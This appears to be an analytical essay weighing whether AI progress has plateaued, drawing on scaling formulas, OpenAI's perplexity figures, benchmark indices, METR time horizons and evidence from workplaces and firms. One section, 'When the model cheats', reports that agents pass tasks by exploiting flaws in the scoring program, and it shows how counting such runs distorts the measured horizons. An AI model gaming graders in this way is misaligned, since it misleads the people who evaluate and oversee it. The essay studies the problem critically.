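This is good evidence that model size matters less than the 2020 formulas suggested. It is weaker evidence that scaling up no longer improves models, because a company that finds a better way to train an 8-billion-parameter model can usually apply it to a larger one. If Hooker is right, developers also still have plenty of inefficiency to remove, which makes a general plateau less likely.

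### Better algorithms

Because the exponents are small, lowering the loss by scaling alone takes much more computation, which makes better training methods valuable. Suppose that a new method leaves the exponents unchanged but lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 20%. To get the same result by scaling, a developer would need about 1.9 times the parameters and 2.2 times the text, or more than four times the computation.

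Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 20 in three years, and by Coveney and Succi's factor of ten billion in about 22 years. Few trends last that long, and researchers may already have found the easiest savings, but a calculation that holds algorithms fixed will greatly overstate the computation needed to reach a distant target.

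### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

When OpenAI released o1, developers were spending far less computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, so they could increase it enormously at a modest cost. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this can continue. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate that a gain that takes 100 times as much computation at answer time would take about 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. A company can afford an increase that large only if reinforcement learning starts as a very small share of its budget, so it couldn't repeat the increase once reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining.

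Computation at answer time looks cheaper by that comparison, but companies pay for it with every answer. If longer reasoning raises the cost of an answer from one cent to a dollar, a million answers cost $1 million instead of $10,000. A dollar per answer may be well worth paying for an open problem in mathematics but not for a recipe.

Returns diminish here too. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, measured how a model's results on mathematics and coding problems improve when it makes many attempts at each. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the improvement follows a power law, although the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The explanation is that a test mixes problems on which the chance of success per attempt differs enormously. Suppose that a quarter of the problems have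 a 10% chance, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in cost lets the model solve roughly another quarter of the problems, in order of difficulty. A better model would improve results across the table by raising the chance of success per attempt. If every chance rose tenfold, or to 100% for the easiest group, the new model would solve more problems with 1,000 attempts than the old one did with 10,000. Ord's concern about cost is therefore most serious if the underlying models stop improving.

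### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (average loss) of the company's models after pretraining. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Pachocki says models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses were measured on OpenAI's own codebase, and because code is more predictable than most prose, they aren't comparable with the 1.94 calculated for Chinchilla.

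The loss fell unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the company's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better because it was larger. The loss then fell from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large improvement by GPT-6.2 and another in a model that OpenAI has not released.

On this measure, most of OpenAI's models did plateau between 2023 and late 2025, so the people who reported trouble with pretraining in 2024 were partly right. But the models kept getting more capable. Over the same period, METR's time horizon grew from minutes to hours, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pachocki notes that reasoning before an answer drastically improves a model's abilities but doesn't lower the perplexity. Improvement on this measure sped up in 2026, which OpenAI attributes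 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

The figures also show that the loss does not have to fall much, since it fell by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5 to the model with the mathematical results. With Coveney and Succi's exponent of 0.05 for computation, a fall of that size would take about 200 times as much computation. Companies can afford that, but not ten billion times as much. The comparison is rough because the exponent comes from different text and later training also contributed to the results. Zvi objects similarly to Pachocki's account, arguing that lower loss and better mathematics could go together simply because everything was improving.

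The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for this, the average loss per token is not comparable before and after the change. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would also score better without being better at other work. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

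Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest loss possible for this code. The models have little left to gain by this measure if it is 0.65, but a lot if it is 0.3. The curve will flatten as the loss approaches that minimum, even if each small reduction brings a larger increase in ability, so a future plateau in the published figures will be hard to interpret.

Comparisons between companies could help separate real improvement from quirks of one company's data. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies with other tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, on test data that every company can use.

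## Capability tests since 2024

A model's abilities can grow while its pretraining loss barely moves, so a plateau in ability would have to show up in tests of ability. Those tests also have faults. Some make progress look faster than it is, and others make scores level off while ability is still improving.

### Many tests on one scale

No single test covers the whole period since 2024, because models score near zero on the hard tests and soon outgrow the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item-response theory, treating each test as a single question and adding a factor s for how sharply scores on that test rise with ability:

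score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two tests can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose that s is 1 for both tests and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1. It scores 12% on the hard test, so that test has a difficulty of 3. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, so its ability is 4. The new model would have scored 98% on the easy test, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, but the index can keep rising as long as someone adds harder tests.

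Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these scores:

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

If progress had stopped with GPT-5, the best score in September 2026 would still have been about 150. The apparent acceleration in the last column depends on which models one picks. Epoch's own fitted trend is steadier, rising by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later edition gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

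If a model saw one test's questions in training, Epoch's index will overestimate its ability, but only slightly, because the index combines many tests. The bias is more serious if every company trains its models for the kinds of test that Epoch includes. The index will then rise faster than the models' ability at other work, and adding more tests of the same kinds won't reveal the problem.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

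SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known programming test, has faults that can raise or lower a model's score. It gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests on the model's fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

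That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, so models that level off near that score might have reached the limit of the test rather than of their ability. But a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test, because the test was designed around that repair, so gains above about 84% may partly reflect memorization. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, and neither rising nor flat scores near the top are now strong evidence about models' ability.

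Faulty questions can hide progress only on the share of a test they make up, but leaked questions can inflate scores on all of it, since a model could in principle memorize the whole test. The best defence against leaks is to keep the questions private, as METR does with many of its tasks.

### ARC-AGI and the two scores for one model

The ARC-AGI tests, run by Chollet's ARC Prize, are meant to measure whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule rather than remember a familiar one. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the system has to apply the same rule to a new grid. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, plain LLMs scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

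ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026) give the best scores so far:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
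| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model tested on the same day with different harnesses. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage how much of a long game's history of moves and results stays in the model's input. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it doesn't favour any company. The like-for-like gain since July is about 33 percentage points, whereas comparing Astra's 99.9% with July's 30.16% would give a gain of about 70.

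The two scores support Marcus's view that the software around a model can matter a great deal, since changing the harness added 37 points with the same model. But the like-for-like scores rose by 62 points in about six months, which a better harness can't explain. Developers may have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, in which case the gain reflects a narrower skill than the test's name suggests. Because one score is already 99.9%, future results on that harness will be flat whether or not models improve.

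### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR turns people's times on its tasks into a horizon for each model:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens.
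3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

One way to write the curve is

chance of success = σ(k × log₂(h / t))

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures give the success curve a slope, k, of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because the curve is so shallow, extending it to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

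Critics often object to METR's 50% success threshold, which makes models look more dependable than they are. The threshold has much less effect on the trend. If k, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. The choice of threshold can still matter for a single release, as it did for Opus 4.5.

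| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 3 |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen, though the newest figures are very uncertain. In a plateau, it would grow without limit.

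In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take 8 hours or more. If a model solves 18 of 31 long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 75%. With a k of 0.4, that range covers a factor of about 13 in the horizon, which is about as wide as the interval for Opus 4.6.

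Noise on this scale could make progress appear to accelerate over a few months, but it could not explain the whole rise. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the horizon had still doubled about every five and a half months since GPT-4. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

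### When the model cheats

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses LLMs and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

The following invented example shows how far apart such horizons can be. An agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. With a k of 0.4, its horizon depends on what METR does with the last group:

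| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | about 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | about 26 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | about 68 hours |

The first and last rows differ by about three doublings, or most of a year of progress at the recent pace. If newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss it, METR's chart could show progress that didn't happen. Counting every cheat as a failure could hide some real progress, since an agent that cheats on a task may have been able to do it without cheating.

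### Tasks that are easy to grade

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are so artificial that the chart has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program scores every task, agents don't have to work with or against anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He also criticizes the sample of people used to measure how long the tasks take humans as very small and biased. Naam argues that tests a machine can mark inevitably favour clear-cut work.

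METR concedes much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR's contractors also know less about a project than the project's regular staff, so they probably take longer, which makes the time horizons too long as a guide to ordinary work. However, if these errors stay the same size over time, they raise or lower the whole trend line without changing its slope.

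The slope would be wrong if models improved faster on tasks that a program can grade than on other tasks. There is good reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning trains models on checkable tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths, but tests in those fields also tend to have answers that are easy to mark. Some progress carries over to messier jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

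METR has also tried to measure agents on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

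The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 later cut the time by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%. These gains are small, and METR says its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but they are still an improvement over the earlier models on a problem that people had already worked over 78 times.

### The update of 20 November 2026

By May 2026 METR's suite had reached the limit of what it could measure, and METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes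 an article in MIT Technology Review.

The horizon is still growing exponentially, with a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The new doubling time is a little longer than 89 days, but in March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, and the tasks have since changed. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and the current growth rate is far from a plateau.

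METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, and a bias in those estimates could distort the trend. A doubling time of 3.6 months means between six and seven doublings over two years. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be for the newest models but correct for the older ones, one of those doublings would be an error, and the corrected doubling time would be about 4.2 months. The estimates for the newest models would have to be about a hundred times too long to account for the whole rise.

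The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

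These results support the view that models' judgment lags behind their programming ability, but they don't show that judgment has stopped improving. Showing that would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks. A yes-or-no verdict on usefulness can hide progress, because a design that needs one correction gets the same mark as a hopeless one. It would also help to know how many evaluations designed by human researchers the same judges would reject. If time horizons grow tenfold and later models still produce nothing that METR's staff can use, critics will have good evidence of a plateau in at least this part of research.

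### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

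By this estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. The estimate includes three models that the company had not released, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. A ratio of 1 would mean a steady pace, and a ratio near 0 would mean a plateau. Allowing for errors that the confidence interval doesn't cover, METR judges that the true ratio could be closer to 3 or to 1.3, which would still be faster than before.

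The ratio could be too high if the earlier rate was unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was 25% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. AECI also measures tasks that are easy to verify, and METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to other tasks. The ratio could also be too low if the pace has picked up again in recent months.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because people gave them little thought. Even if they are accurate,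 the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

Higher spending is another possible explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept increasing its compute, but if compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it can't explain why progress was faster in the second. Other spending, such as on more researchers or experiments, could still have contributed. METR had data on headcount and on what Anthropic spent running AI agents, but outsiders can't see enough of the analysis to separate the effects. Spending and AI assistance also overlap as explanations, because running AI assistants costs money.

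A third possibility is that progress got easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which gave developers more improvement for the same effort. METR similarly says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The cause matters for future progress because gains from a new technique can run out, while AI assistance could keep increasing as the models get better. Davidson also argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would quickly cancel the benefits of that labour. Such a shortage could still appear later. METR found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but is not confident that it would have recognized one.

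Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation for access.

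METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like evidence of rapid progress. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of the evidence. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, so it is weaker evidence of an acceleration than a public test with the same result would be.

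## Performance in real work

In METR's tests, an agent gets a well-defined task and, usually, a program checks the result. People at work often have neither, so agents could keep improving on tests without becoming much more useful. Some of the best evidence about real work comes from AI companies, which have started to publish how often agents complete the jobs their researchers give them. Those researchers know the tools unusually well, and the companies benefit from good results, so a typical firm would probably do worse.

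### OpenAI's own research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish a research task without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), for technical questions and for building environments.

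| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents do better than the 46% figure suggests when monitoring a training run overnight, and worse when rewriting the software behind ChatGPT.

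OpenAI had explained its method in September. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and the company sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Most of METR's task lengths, by contrast, are based on how long people took to do the tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks succeeded, 35 failed and 35 were unclear, the published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

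According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the model. For example, if an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, its overall rate climbs from 47% to 57% when monitoring rises from 40% to 60% of its work. A change in tasks could also lower the rate. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, and those are harder.

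A model's success with human help doesn't measure what it can do alone. OpenAI found that, from January to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

### From 46% at three hours to 80% at a quarter of an hour

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the longest task that agents can complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI, he gets about 16 minutes after raising the success rates to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, he gets about nine minutes, based on a similar chart for a single period that the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

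These lengths sound incompatible with a 46% success rate at two to four hours, but they can lie on the same curve. METR's success curve, which OpenAI's data needn't follow exactly, can also take the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t the task length, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness. On a scale of doublings, the middle of OpenAI's shorter band is about 2.8 hours and that of its longer band is 5.7. The left-hand side is −0.16 for 46% and −0.62 for 35%, so one doubling costs 0.46, which is k. Each halving of the task therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6:

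| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5.7 hours | 35% |
| 2.8 hours | 46% |
| 85 minutes | 57% |
| 42 minutes | 68% |
| 21 minutes | 77% |
| 11 minutes | 84% |

On this curve, success falls to 80% at a task length of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he adjusted the success rates and this calculation doesn't. But a curve this shallow should fall to 80% at a short task length. The slope is close to the 0.4 that METR's results give for Claude Opus 4.5, so success falls with task length at about the same rate on tests and in real work. The big difference is in the length at which success falls to 50%, which is about 2.2 hours on this curve, compared with METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

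The same curve implies a success rate of about 17% on tasks that take 24 working hours, or three days. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, but at that rate the intern would fail about five in six three-day tasks if left unsupervised.

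An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If another 10% of requests were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and on this curve the 80% length would drop from 16 minutes to about 6. Naam is therefore right to adjust for such requests, though the size of the adjustment is uncertain. Errors in the time estimates have a similar effect. If some jobs that OpenAI estimates at 15 minutes really take three hours, agents will fail many of them, and short tasks will look harder than they are.

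### A plateau, slow growth or a gap

Naam compares the lengths of the real tasks with the lengths that tests would predict, using a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He finds that the predicted length is 33 times the real one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which implies predictions of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

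Some of this gap comes from the way METR defines task length. Its programmers are new to each project, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. The predictions also go beyond anything METR had measured when its May chart ended. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. A large gap therefore remains without his rule of thumb, but part of it comes from measuring task length differently.

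If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would amount to a delay of about a year and a half, because 33 is about five doublings and METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap at 80% success has been growing since June.

OpenAI's March and October figures give a rough check on this. Repeating the curve calculation for March, when success fell more steeply with length, gives these lengths:

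| Success required | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6 times |

At METR's doubling time, the length would have grown about 3.8-fold over those seven months. Naam's rule gives almost the same growth when applied to OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, which rose at 16.4 points a year. Agents nearly kept up with that trend on jobs where people accept frequent failure, but fell far behind it on jobs where people need an 80% success rate.

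The 80% row is the least reliable because it extrapolates far from only two points. If the March success rate for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% length for March would have been 9 minutes, and growth since then would have been 1.9-fold. The change in what researchers delegate could distort every row. Still, the figures don't look much like a plateau, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled. They are consistent with growth at every level, with the slowest growth where Naam looked for it.

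Naam (2026) doesn't claim a plateau either. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and concedes that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he mainly argues against the forecast that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

Zvi argues the opposite in a post that predates Naam's November essay. He relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, and he sees no bottleneck to further acceleration. Naam replies to this kind of evidence that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two sides are partly discussing different things, because Anthropic's index combines tests, and test scores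 can rise twice as fast without performance on real tasks doing the same. Anthropic could settle more of the dispute by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has.

Naam's 80% threshold is a choice. A researcher who can check a result in five minutes may happily use an agent that fails half the time, as OpenAI's researchers evidently do. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, although the company doesn't pay list prices and the researchers don't spend their own money. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll is weak evidence of productivity because OpenAI makes the model, but it suggests that agents can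 be worth using at success rates well below 80%.

### What developers produce

In early 2025, METR, a research group outside the AI companies, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. With AI allowed, the developers took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

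The models in that trial are long out of date. METR repeated the experiment and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work on which AI helps most. A tool's effect is hard to measure, even in a randomized trial, once people refuse to work without it. The earlier trial's finding that developers can badly misjudge their own speed still applies.

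When AI increases the amount of coding, the amount of finished software doesn't necessarily grow as much. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

A difference this large can arise even if the AI's code isn't bad. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and testing, design and coordination take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% as long, so a team can make about 30% more releases. But coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, and some of the extra activity may be code that people later discard or repair.

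Developpez's *L'IA n'apporte « aucun bénéfice financier » à la plupart des entreprises* reports that programmers used Claude Fable to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The result contained more than 13,000 blocks marked "unsafe", which means that Rust's compiler doesn't fully check them for memory errors, and some files had nearly 10,000 lines. Counting lines of code would show a huge productivity gain, but maintainers will use some of the time saved to clean up the code.

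### What firms earn

There is even less evidence that AI raises profits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). His evidence is that revenue per employee and profit margins are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. Several of those seven sell chips and computing power to other companies, so their gains don't show that using AI is profitable.

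Company-wide averages can also miss benefits. If AI makes a tenth of a firm's work 20% faster, the firm saves less than 2% of its labour, which one bad quarter could easily hide. Slok's figures are therefore good evidence against a large effect on most firms, but only weak evidence that there is no effect.

Surveys show similar results. The article on Slok's note also mentions a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 90% of whom reported no productivity gain from AI in the past three years. For much of that period, agents could do little. More recently, McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

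The share of firms with gains could stay flat while the gains themselves grow, since a firm whose gain rises from $1 million to $50 million counts once in both years. But if agents were starting to produce gains at many firms that had none before, the share should have risen, and by August it had not. This fits the AI100 panel's complaint that AI does not yet earn back what it costs.

### Explaining the gap

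Unreliability is the explanation most damaging to the models. Its cost depends on how long checking takes. If a person reviews every result and redoes the failures by hand, then

time with an agent = review time + (1 − p) × time by hand

For a three-hour task with p = 46% and a 30-minute review, this comes to about 2 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 53 minutes. With the 23% success rate from March, the saving is only 11 minutes, so doubling the success rate saves almost five times as much time. But if the review takes two hours, using the agent wastes time at either rate. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

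Review is itself a bottleneck, and the models' limitations only partly explain it. Firms reviewed code before LLMs existed, and a team with only one person who can approve changes won't release twice as much code just because its programmers write twice as much. More reliable models would need less checking, and better tests would make checking faster. The models' limitations explain the bottleneck to the extent that their work needs more review than a colleague's would.

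An agent can also fail because it lacks context. It may not know that the team tried the same idea last spring, or that a client hates a certain format. If nobody wrote this down, the agent can't look it up. A new employee without this context would make the same mistake, but would usually ask and remember the answer later. A model that doesn't notice what it is missing, or can't retain what it learns on the job, has a real limit. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", which is a similar problem.

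Slow adoption wouldn't count as a limit of the models. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, but use outside the company was lower and less even. Slok gives a similar reason for AI's small effect on the economy, which is that traditional companies hesitate to pay for the newest models.

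Low adoption helps explain weak returns at a bank or a retailer, but it can't explain why agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks inside OpenAI, where almost everyone already uses them. Those failures must come mostly from the models, the tools around them, or the instructions and information people provide.

The last explanation is that tests are unrepresentative, which was Witkin's objection to METR's chart. Lee also points out that real tasks depend on one another and can change halfway through. A test that leaves this out is flawed and misleads its readers, but weakness at such work is still a limit of the models, which a better test would reveal.

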